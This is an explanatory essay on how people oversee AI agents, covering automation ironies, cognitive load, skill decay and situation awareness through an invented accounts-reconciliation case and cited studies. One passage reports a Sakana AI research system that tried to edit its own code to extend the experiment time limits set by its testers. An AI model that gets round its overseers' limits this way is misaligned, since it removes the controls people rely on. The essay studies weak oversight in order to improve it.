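# Automation, cognitive load and the spread of errors when AI agents are weakly overseen

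## Agents, automation and the person who oversees them

Automation moves work from people to machines, but it usually leaves a person responsible for watching the machine. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model and tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little instruction between them. Its overseer, the person who watches it, is often the same person who gave it the work. Decades before language models existed, psychologists and engineers studied how people oversee automation in industrial plants and on flight decks. They repeatedly found that people who stop doing a job can become worse at noticing when it goes wrong.

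In an invented example, a firm runs an agent every night to reconcile its customer accounts by matching the payments and refunds in the bank's file against the entries in the firm's books. One night the agent treats refunds as charges. A £40 refund should lower a customer's balance by £40, but the agent adds £40 instead, leaving the balance £80 too high. It makes the same mistake when it checks its totals, so they agree. The next morning, a clerk opens a summary that lists every account as reconciled. Her approval releases the balances to a billing program, which sends payment reminders to customers who owe nothing.

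The agent lightens the clerk's load by taking over hours of matching. But matching was also how she got to know the accounts, so she now knows less about what happened overnight (researchers call this knowledge situation awareness) and catches fewer errors. The errors she misses carry over into the reminders, the sales figures and the next night's run, which starts from the wrong balances. When a customer complains, it is hard to say whether the clerk, the manager who bought the agent or the company that built it is responsible. This sequence tends to happen, but it is not inevitable. If the clerk spent some of the saved hours checking a sample of accounts by hand, she might catch more errors than she used to. Each step in the sequence needs its own evidence.

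### From a goal to actions

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives a working definition of an agent as a system that receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts by calling tools or other agents, observes the results and updates its plan. The system repeats this cycle until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The definition also specifies human oversight "at a frequency substantially lower than the action frequency", so sparse oversight is part of what makes a system an agent, and a chatbot that answers a single question does not count. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reduces the cycle to three steps (gather context, act, observe the outcome) and calls the software that keeps it running a "harness".

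*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes such a system as having two parts. A language model interprets the goal and writes a plan, and an action layer carries out the plan with tools, memory and outside services. In the accounts case, the goal is to reconcile yesterday's accounts, and the plan is to fetch the bank's file and the ledger, match them, post corrections and write a summary. Nobody told the agent how the bank's file marks a refund, so it had to decide that itself. Passi and Singh would say that the firm has delegated discretion, the judgment about how to do the task, as well as action.

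They use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the distance between what a user asks for and what the agent does. One of their examples is a system for automating scientific research that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. The testers set time limits on experiments. When an experiment ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment run faster.

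How much an agent does alone depends heavily on its settings. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) separates an agent's action space, which its tools define, from its autonomy, which depends on how someone has configured it. With the same tools, an accounts agent could pause before every posting or run all night without pausing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also separates autonomy from capability, meaning how well an agent scores on tests, and notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. At the lowest level in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the user drives the work and the agent acts only when the user calls on it, so an agent that posts entries overnight while no one is awake is well above that level.

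### Steering, monitoring and auditing

A person can oversee an agent before it starts, while it works or after it has finished. Passi and Singh call these practices steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. An older account of supervisory control from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) makes a similar division, breaking the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience.

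Steering covers both limits and advice. The clerk, or whoever sets up the agent, can restrict which files it opens, cap its spending and require approval before certain actions. She can also tell it how to work. One line about how the bank marks refunds would have prevented the problem, but she would have had to foresee the mistake. Passi and Singh watched a computational biology laboratory testing agents on research tasks argue over how much detail to put in the prompt. A sparse prompt left the agent to invent the method, while a very detailed one made the scientists spell out so much that there was little point in delegating. In one small trial there, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed prompt used more tokens, the units of text that determine what a run costs.

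Monitoring means watching the agent while there is still time to stop it, and overnight jobs get little of it because nobody is at work. When someone is watching, a good cue helps more than a complete feed. The laboratory had an agent label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher plotted the left and right front legs as two lines, which should alternate in a walking fly, so he could see at a glance if the analysis no longer matched the fly's movement. For the accounts, a similar cue might be a running count of refunds posted as credits, shown beside the bank's count of refunds. Cues can miss errors, though. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them shifts every label by one video frame, but the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

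The clerk's morning approval is a limited form of auditing. Passi and Singh found that most research on human oversight and many of the systems they examined lean towards auditing. A result can pass an audit even if the method behind it is faulty. In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and the test marked it correct. The team discovered the shortcut only by going back through the agent's steps.

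The clerk's problem is easier in one respect, because comparing her wrong numbers with the bank's own refund total would expose them. No check on the final figures would have caught the fly. Retracing the steps also takes a lot of work. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, which left a log of 7,230 words for anyone who wanted to retrace the answer.

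### The stages and degree of automation

The usual framework for describing exactly how much of a job a machine has taken over comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which starts from the observation that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. The model has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The machine's share of each stage can range from low to high. Designers were meant to choose a level for each stage by considering its effects on the person. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* lists the harmful effects as mental workload, complacency (monitoring less than the risk warrants), reduced situation awareness and loss of skill.

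Three tools that the clerk might use occupy different places in this scheme.

| Stage | Calculator | Recommendation system | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The clerk finds the figures and keys them in | The system loads payments and ledger entries | The agent fetches the files and chooses which to open |
| Analysis | The calculator does the sums; the clerk does the rest | The system matches payments to accounts | The agent matches them and works out what each line means |
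| Decision | The clerk decides | The system proposes an entry; the clerk accepts or rejects it | The agent chooses the entry |
| Action | The clerk posts it | The clerk posts it | The agent posts it |

The last two rows matter most for oversight. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) also separates agents from systems that only predict and recommend, because agents plan, keep track of where they are and act on the world. With a recommendation system, nothing reaches the books until the clerk acts, though she may act carelessly. An agent can change the books without her unless someone has configured it to stop.

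The degree of automation rises as the machine does more within a stage and as it moves into the later stages. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested how a higher degree affects people when the machine fails. They gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half, the automation highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student judged whether the pair would come too close and stepped in if so. For the other half, the automation resolved these conflicts itself. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of 30. Students with the lower degree of automation resolved those six faster.

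The participants were students in a simulator, and an accounts office would probably not keep using an automation that fails one time in five, so a firm cannot use the experiment to estimate how much slower its own staff would be. If anything, people have more reason to stay alert with a machine that fails that often than with a good agent.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. They automate every task they can work out how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought about supporting.

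The operator is left to monitor the machine and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails. Taking over is harder, because something has already gone wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions. The operator then needs more skill than average but is likely to have less, since an expert who has spent years only watching may become a novice again. Bainbridge pointed to studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and swung back and forth around the target.

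Knowledge also decays, because people recall best what they use often. They build this kind of understanding by acting and seeing what happens, and she did not think that classroom teaching could replace that. She suggested that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for a person to monitor an automated system well. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also have to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, even though the plant installed it because it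 makes those decisions better than a person can. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

A clerk who reconciled accounts by hand for ten years knows that refunds pile up after Christmas and many balances fall in January. A January list with hardly any falling balances would bother her before she could say why. Her successor, who has only approved summaries, has no such experience to compare the list with.

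Bainbridge's five-page paper reasons from earlier studies, and Bainbridge had in mind machines whose rules someone had fully specified. Parts of the argument are weaker when applied to office work. A plant operator may have minutes or seconds to act, while a clerk who suspects a problem can usually stop and redo the work. Other parts are stronger. A physical process that drifts out of range can set off an alarm, but a misread refund does not, so the error is caught only if somebody suspects a problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that Bainbridge's irony does apply to AI agents, and that extended use wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It is a position paper, and it describes the evidence on agents as still emerging.

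### What a person in the loop can lack

On paper, the clerk is a "human in the loop", a person who approves or completes part of a system's work. Someone "on the loop" watches from further away and interrupts when necessary. Companies rely on this idea. Passi and Singh note that when OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control".

Passi and Singh answer that effective oversight has four components: knowing what the system can and cannot do, observing what it is doing, controlling how it behaves, and intervening in time when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is no use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Oversight is effective when it catches and corrects the errors it is meant to catch, and weak when the overseer lacks the knowledge, view, control or time to stop an error before it does harm.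 The clerk can still approve the accounts every morning when oversight is weak.

Suppose nobody has told the overseer that the agent interprets each line in the bank's file itself. She assumes it follows the firm's old matching rules, so she looks for the mistakes those rules used to produce, such as duplicate payments, and finds none.

The person overseeing an agent may know that it can misread refunds but be unable to see them individually because her screen shows only totals. The individual entries are in a log of several thousand lines, which she can open but can't realistically read before lunch.

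In a third version, she does spot a refund on the wrong side of an account, but she has no useful control. She can approve the night's work or reject all of it, and only the IT department can change the agent's instructions or suspend its access to the books. Rejecting everything would leave the firm without balances for the day, so she approves the work and emails IT.

Finally, she might have all of that but no time to act. Suppose the firm has moved the billing run to six in the morning, and she starts at nine. She finds the error within minutes and corrects it properly, but the reminders went out three hours earlier.

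The firm's records would look much the same in every version, with a named employee's approval beside the night's accounts. Passi and Singh warn that people in this position become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They also found that the builders of the agents they observed tend to provide for intervention, and sometimes control, but neglect knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

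The four conditions cover what an overseer must have, but they leave out whether the overseer actually checks the work. A clerk with a clear screen, full authority and a free morning can still glance at the total and approve it.

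## Cognitive load: what automation removes, what it adds and what goes unpractised

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory, which holds whatever they are thinking about at that moment. Firms often automate work to reduce this demand. An agent does remove much of the effort of doing the work, but someone then has to read what it did and decide whether to believe it. A clerk who approves the accounts after a glance at the total may be careless, or may have little attention left to check them. A person who no longer does the work may also lose some of the skill needed to judge it.

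### Load, work, fatigue and stress

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), a proposal for cyber-defence displays on submarines, puts the limit of working memory at about four chunks, or meaningful units, when people cannot rehearse them. Checking a single refund could use all four, because the clerk has to remember the amount, the balance before the posting, how the bank marks the line and whether the ledger treats a refund as a plus or a minus. If the phone rings, she will probably have to start again.

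Cognitive load is how much a person has to keep in mind at once, so a long task can have a low load and a short one a high load. A clerk may take a long time to match 300 payments, but the load stays low if they all carry the right reference number. A single disputed refund is a smaller job with a higher load. An agent that takes over the matching could therefore cut her morning's work from four hours to half an hour, but the remaining work would be much more demanding per minute.

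Fatigue builds up and stays with her after she closes the file. High load can cause it, but so can a bad night's sleep or a long stretch of dull work. Stress is a reaction to demands she fears she cannot meet, or to what will happen if she fails. If her manager blamed her for the last batch of wrong reminders, even an easy check may be stressful. Researchers can easily measure one of these and then write about another, so it matters what they recorded.

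### How researchers measure load

The most common measure of cognitive load is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. Many researchers simply average the six ratings. The questionnaire costs little to use, but people fill it in from memory and can only report effort they noticed.

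A secondary task avoids that problem. The researcher gives people something trivial to do alongside the main task, such as pressing a button whenever they feel a buzz. The more attention the main task takes, the longer they take to respond to the buzz and the more likely they are to miss it.

Researchers can also estimate cognitive load from brain activity, heart rate, eye movements or sweat on the skin. Conklin and colleagues cite laboratory work in which estimates that combined several such signals were more than 90% accurate, but they point out that the equipment is impractical on a submarine, and it would be awkward in an accounts office too. Using AI may also change how these signals relate to performance. In *AI Assisted Coding Registered Report* (2026), skin activity correlated with how well people programmed when they worked without AI, but not when they worked with it. A signal that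 tracks performance in people working without AI could therefore mislead a firm that uses it to monitor people supervising agents.

These measures can disagree. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, gave 20 computer science students six pieces of Java code to read. The students could use Google's chatbot Gemini while reading three of the pieces, and after each piece they took a comprehension quiz without it. During both the reading and the quiz, a small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every three to five seconds, and they pressed a button when they felt it. They responded 11.2% more slowly on the tasks with AI, which suggests a higher load. Yet their NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly, and their quiz scores were nearly the same, averaging 3.22 out of 4 for code read with Gemini available and 3.23 for code read without it.

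Typing interferes with pressing a button, so White and colleagues left out the moments when students were typing to Gemini. The slowdown remained. During the quiz, when nobody had AI, students also responded 6.9% more slowly if they had used it to read the code. White and colleagues interpret this as load carrying over from reading to the quiz. Alternatively, students who had relied on Gemini's explanation may still have had more of the code to work out for themselves.

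The experiment is limited because its participants were beginners who read at most 70 lines at a time and used a chatbot rather than an agent. Responding 11% more slowly also does not mean carrying 11% more load. The statistical model assumes that AI slows every student by the same proportion, which can make a result from 20 people look more certain than it is. But if the pattern holds for overseers, they cannot judge how much attention they have left by how hard the work feels.

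### The effort that automation removes

*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) compared how people programmed with and without a language model. Writing code by hand made up 99.3% of their implementation activity without the model and 48.2% with it. The model supplied the syntax and library details that had slowed people down when they worked alone.

Developers who use agents also report relief. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of them in August and September 2026. Of these, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, and 72% said tasks took less mental effort. These are opinions, and the survey covered only current users, so it excluded anyone who had given up on agents because checking them was too much trouble.

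This relief can help oversight. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, people with the model finished the earlier stages sooner and had more time to verify the result. Of the 16 participants who left the implementation to the AI, 11 used the verification stage to go through the code themselves, checking its quality and whether it followed their intended approach. The accounts clerk would be doing roughly the same if she spent her saved hours checking a sample of accounts. However, participants in the experiment had no other work to do.

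### The effort of checking

Reviewing a program someone else wrote means working out why each line is there, keeping those reasons in mind and comparing them with what the program was supposed to do. An overseer who tried to read everything an agent wrote would also fall behind within seconds. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens a second, against an adult reading speed of about five.

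Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this burden in *When Help Hurts*, an experiment summarised on the CHI 2026 map, a website that reviews papers from a human-computer interaction conference. Sixty participants worked on three Python programming tasks. The researchers compared working without AI with three ways of using a language model: suggestions inside the code, a chat window and structured prompts. All three used the same model, so any difference between them came from the way people used it.

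In a study by Fan and colleagues, AI lowered workload, sped people up and made their programs more accurate. The researchers also built an index of "verification load", the effort of checking and repairing what the AI produced. They based it on people's behaviour rather than self-reports, using failed runs, the time until the program first compiled (became runnable), the amount of code people wrote and then changed, pauses, and switches between activities. Stress and fatigue rose over the series of tasks, and the index partly accounted for the rise.

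This helps explain how a tool can make each task easier and still leave people tired. The researchers assigned how people worked but not how much they checked, so the experiment does not prove that checking caused the tiredness. Someone who paused could have been verifying a line, or could already have been tired and staring at it. The experiment also took place mostly in a single session, so it cannot show whether people check more efficiently after a month.

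Wu and colleagues found the same combination of relief and effort outside the laboratory. They asked developers about ten activities involved in supervising agents, and 63% rated at least five as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents gave such ratings and also agreed that agents had reduced their workload. Developers most often gave these ratings to understanding code they had not written (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%) and dealing with doubt about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

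These answers don't contradict each other if workload and cognitive load are different things. Someone can do less work in total and find what remains harder, especially if the agent has taken all the easy parts. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed developers over time, their accounts suggest a similar shift from doing the work to supervising it. The study's quantitative results show a change in the balance between creating and verifying code, but they don't show an increase in reviewing. Some of the effort that seems new may therefore be effort developers were already making, which they notice more now that the agent does the typing.

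Responsibility also adds to the load. A participant interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said that AI had not eased the load at all: "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it". People who review this way probably catch more errors, but they save much less time. Most others will look for something quicker than reading every line, and 69% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents.

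### Too little to do

Between these bursts of checking, an overseer may have almost nothing to do. Young and Stanton (2002) proposed that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task is undemanding, so an idle person may have less attention to spare than expected. They tested the idea in a driving simulator, at levels of automation up to a car that controlled both its speed and its steering. Drivers did a side task on a screen whenever they could spare the attention, and Young and Stanton counted the correct answers for each second spent looking at the side task. As automation increased, drivers had more time for the side task but gave fewer correct answers per second of looking.

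If this is right, an overseer who has been idle has less attention to give to an emergency than one who has been moderately busy. This is uncertain, because relaxed drivers may simply have seen no reason to hurry through the side task. The general pattern has stronger support. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation lowers workload but tends to worsen performance when the automation fails.

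Staying alert with little to do is also tiring. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews reviewed research on vigilance, the ability to watch for rare signals over a long period. People rated the workload of these watches as high on the NASA-TLX, and they finished less engaged and more distressed than they started. Blood flow to the brain declined during the watch as detection got worse. The reviewers concluded that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them.

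A quiet screen can mean low or high load, depending on what the person watching it is doing. Someone who lets her mind wander is underloaded and may be slow to react, while someone who tries to watch every line will wear herself out, which fits Bainbridge's doubts about monitoring. Young and Stanton studied drivers, and the vigilance experiments mostly used simple signals on a display, so their results apply best to people who monitor agents live. They apply less well to the accounts clerk, who reads a summary in the morning and can take a break whenever she likes.

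### Several agents at once

In practice, people usually start another agent instead of watching one for an hour. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly run several AI coding sessions in parallel, and found that they usually opened another session because they had nothing to do while an agent worked. Participants most commonly ran three sessions at once and estimated, on average, that parallel sessions accounted for 45% of their coding. One participant, who used to be idle while code compiled, now runs five or six sessions and spends that time answering the agents' questions.

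Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many agents one person can keep busy. If an agent can work alone for a time N before it needs attention, and each visit takes a time I, one person can serve at most (N + I) / I agents. Suppose each agent works for ten minutes and then stops with a question that takes two minutes to answer. One person could keep six of them busy. But if she also spends three minutes checking what each agent has done, a visit takes five minutes and the limit falls to three. A developer who runs six agents would then have to leave some of them waiting or skip the checks.

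The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the agents need her attention one at a time and that she can switch between them without time or effort. Long and colleagues' participants had trouble keeping track of their sessions. One became absorbed in the details of one window and "couldn't even remember" what they had told Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, in another. Others missed alerts or discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question they had never seen. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort.

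Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a set of displays that plans which tasks can run side by side, records each session and shows which agent needs attention. Sixteen people at the company each had 20 minutes for six programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for a comparable set without it. They completed an average of 5.69 tasks with the tool and 4.19 without it, and ran about one more agent at their busiest moment when using it. They also reported that they switched less and that keeping track took less effort.

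They did not report a significant improvement in how much control they felt or in how well their interventions redirected an agent. The tasks also did not require anyone to review the code. The experiment therefore shows that a better display lets people keep more agents working, which is useful, but it cannot show that they would catch more errors. If a firm responds by giving everyone another agent to supervise, it loses the benefit of the lower load.

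For *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Ranganathan and Ye spent eight months studying a US technology company with about 200 employees, observing people at work two days a week and holding more than 40 interviews. The company offered AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into breaks and evenings, often without being asked. Some sent a last prompt before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away, and later realised that their breaks were no longer restful.

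Many kept several threads open, checking AI output in one while they worked on another. Engineers also had to correct code that product managers and designers had started writing with AI. Ye told Counts, who interviewed her for the University of California, that people spoke of momentum when they described moments of prompting, but sometimes said they felt busier or more stretched when they looked back on the whole experience.

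Ranganathan and Ye warn that this pattern can lead to cognitive fatigue and weaker decisions. They infer this from what they saw and heard. They report no measurements of fatigue or counts of errors, and they had no similar company without AI for comparison. The study is better evidence that people fill the time AI saves than of what the extra work does to their judgment. Employers can encourage the habit. A Harvard Business Review article excerpted in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) describes firms that reward employees for the number of tokens they use. It also found that some ways of using AI can help reduce burnout.

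### Offloading and skill

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, to reduce the thinking that a task requires. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) propose measuring offloading to AI as the fraction of a task's cognitive effort that the person hands to the tool. They note that existing measures of reliance use self-reports or how often people adopt a tool's output. Two clerks might accept the same reconciliation, one after working through the refunds herself and the other after reading a single line. Counting acceptances would give them the same score, although the second clerk offloaded nearly all the effort.

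Cognitive load affects how well a person checks an agent's work at the time, but offloading work to the agent can affect their checking long afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues make the strongest claim about this: "Oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that reliable oversight requires skills, including knowledge of the task and critical judgment, which people keep by using them. Delegating work to an agent removes occasions to use those skills, so they conclude that people who use agents become less able to oversee those agents.

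For the argument to work, it must also be true that practice at checking does not make up for lost practice at doing the work, and that the loss is large enough to make overseers miss the errors they are there to catch. A clerk who has become slower at reconciling accounts by hand may still recognise a wrong refund. There is some evidence for each premise, but no study that Mitchell and colleagues describe follows the same people through every step, from delegating work to an agent to missing its errors months later.

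### Does an overseer need the skill?

Mitchell and colleagues treat knowledge of the task as a prerequisite for intervening. This is plausible, since an expert can notice that a result looks wrong before she knows why. But some checks don't require that knowledge; for example, anyone can compare the clerk's refund total with the bank's. A supporter of better tools would say designers should build more checks like this, and interfaces that require less of their users.

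Some interfaces do demand less. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), participants used the NASA-TLX to rate their workload with cartokit, a tool that let them edit their work both directly and through written instructions to an AI. When they had to reproduce something, the average was 4.9 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 10.0 for GitHub Copilot. A version of cartokit without written instructions scored 4.3. The low load therefore seems to come from the direct editing, and adding an AI did little to change it. The ratings do not measure whether people noticed more mistakes.

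Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the case for tools, but object that explanations and logs only help reviewers who understand the task and still have the ability and energy to use them. They add that a wrong explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

Their reply is persuasive for errors that nobody foresaw. Someone had to know that the bank's refund total was worth comparing. In the fly laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, the plot of the left and right legs worked as a cue because the lead researcher knew how a fly walks. With tools like these, the person on duty may need little skill, but somebody in the organisation still needs it, and that person also has to get practice somewhere. For routine errors, though, a well-designed check may protect a firm even if its clerks have forgotten how to reconcile an account.

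### What happens when people stop practising

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, comparing colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 procedures. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% after it.

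A fall of six percentage points is worrying, because each missed adenoma is a missed chance to prevent cancer. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the system to show them where to look. But Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it, so something else could have caused the fall. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients in the second period, below the unaided rate in the first. If lost skill were the only cause, one would expect the AI to have made up for more of it.

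Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. A change of habit might explain the result better, and habits can change back. A patient on the day is no better off if the doctor has stopped searching so hard than if the doctor has forgotten how to search, but the difference matters to the argument about practice because correcting a bad habit may be much easier than retraining. The doctors also had not delegated the procedure, as they were still holding the instrument and looking at the screen.

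*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, completed tasks with a Python library they did not know. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the group that had the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the other group. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. This is a particular problem for oversight, because finding out why code fails is a large part of checking an agent's work. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could have been due to chance.

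This design rules out many of the alternative explanations for the colonoscopy study's result. However, the programmers failed to acquire a new skill rather than losing one they already had. The researchers also tested them straight after a single session, and someone who learned less on the first day might catch up by the end of the week. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that people who learn a task with an agent from the start will never become good enough to oversee it. Shen and Tamkin's result supports that worry more directly than it supports the idea that experts decline.

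*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) attracted the most attention of the three studies but is probably the weakest for this purpose. Kosmyna and colleagues used electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity, meaning that activity in different parts of the brain was less closely linked, and many of them could not quote from the essay they had just written. Mitchell and colleagues cite the study as initial evidence of a cognitive drawback.

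People who are doing less of a task might be expected to show lower connectivity during it, and this need not mean that they have lost any skill. To test for a loss, Kosmyna and colleagues invited participants back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. Only 18 came. The former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already done so three times. In a comment on the preprint, Stanković and colleagues criticised the small sample, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in the reported results. The study gives a reason to investigate further, but it is too weak to support a claim of lasting damage to skill.

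### Practice that survives delegation

Handing over a task reduces practice at it, but how much depends on what the person does next. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants who left the coding to the AI assistant tended to do badly on the quiz, while those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, did much better. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who learned more may simply have been more curious, but having it available did not force anyone to stop thinking about the work.

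In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. This fits the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that the comparison is misleading because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow and authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to settle into good habits.

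Their reply shows why adapting to agents may be harder, but not that people will fail to adapt. A more specific difficulty is that people adapt when they notice something going wrong, and the students in White and colleagues' experiment did not notice that they had less attention to spare. About a quarter also relied on Gemini's explanations instead of reading the code. A clerk whose judgment is slipping gets no warning as long as the agent is usually right, because an approval that goes unchallenged seems to her like a good decision.

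Reviewing an agent's work can itself be practice. A clerk who decides how to treat ten refunds before looking at what the agent did uses much the same judgment as when she reconciled accounts by hand, and she finds out at once if her answers differ from the agent's. She gets no such practice if she just presses "approve". "Oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore slightly wrong about the cause. On the evidence so far, the danger lies in handing over the thinking, and careful oversight is one of the few parts of the job that still require the overseer to think. But it also carries the highest load, so a busy person has the most reason to cut it.

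The argument also depends on the person having had the skill to begin with. The product managers and designers whom Ranganathan and Ye observed had begun to write code they would once have left to engineers, and they had not built up that skill through years of practice. Their firm relied on the engineers to find the mistakes, and the engineers fitted this checking around their own work.

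## Situation awareness and being out of the loop

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what comes next. Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with automated systems, defined these as three levels, each depending on the one before. Someone who never sees a change cannot work out what it means, and someone who misunderstands it will probably predict the wrong thing. For a person overseeing an AI agent, situation awareness means knowing what the agent has changed, whether the changes serve the goal and what the agent will do next.

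The clerk who approves the accounts can answer very little of this, because her summary doesn't mention the misread refunds. If a colleague showed her those postings, she would still have to realise that they had raised balances that should have fallen. She could then predict the mistaken reminders and the same error the next night.

Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, follow Endsley in defining "out of the loop" as the loss of one or more of these levels. Two of the air crashes they discuss illustrate losses at different levels. The crew of an Eastern Airlines jet lost the first level when they concentrated on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending. The crew of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 may have lost the second.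 According to a presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, they may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. The display showed the number without its unit, so they could have read it correctly and still misunderstood what they had told the aircraft to do.

A "human in the loop" can lack situation awareness. For example, a clerk may have to approve account balances without knowing what she is approving.

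### Freezing the task and asking

People who have missed something usually don't know they missed it, so asking them how aware they feel is of limited use. Endsley's alternative is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. A researcher freezes a simulation at a moment the participants cannot predict, hides the displays and asks them about the situation. Someone directing simulated air traffic might have to say where the aircraft are, which ones are climbing and which pair will come too close. The researcher compares the answers with the simulator's record.

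A firm could do much the same with an agent by pausing it, closing the log and asking the overseer which records the agent has changed, whether any change conflicts with the instructions and what the agent will do next. The firm can check the last answer by letting the agent continue. For example, it might ask the clerk what the agent will record if tomorrow's bank file contains a £40 refund to a customer who owes nothing. The books should show a £40 credit to the customer, but this agent will record a £40 debt. If the clerk predicts the credit, she understands the bookkeeping but not what her agent does.

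Freezing a task to question people interrupts the work, and repeated questions teach them what to look out for. It also tests memory, so a person who knows where to find a figure can do her job well and still fail the question when the screen goes blank. Griffiths and colleagues left situation awareness out of their air traffic experiment because measuring it would have lengthened the sessions and interrupted the task. Other researchers infer awareness from behaviour, such as whether people follow a wrong recommendation. This is more convenient, but it cannot distinguish people who did not know about a problem from people who knew and failed to act.

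### Trust, attention and access to a log

Trust is an expectation about how well an agent will perform, whereas awareness is knowledge of what it is doing on a particular occasion. A clerk may trust her agent because it has been right for a year and still know nothing about last night's run, while a colleague who has never trusted it may know every entry it posted.

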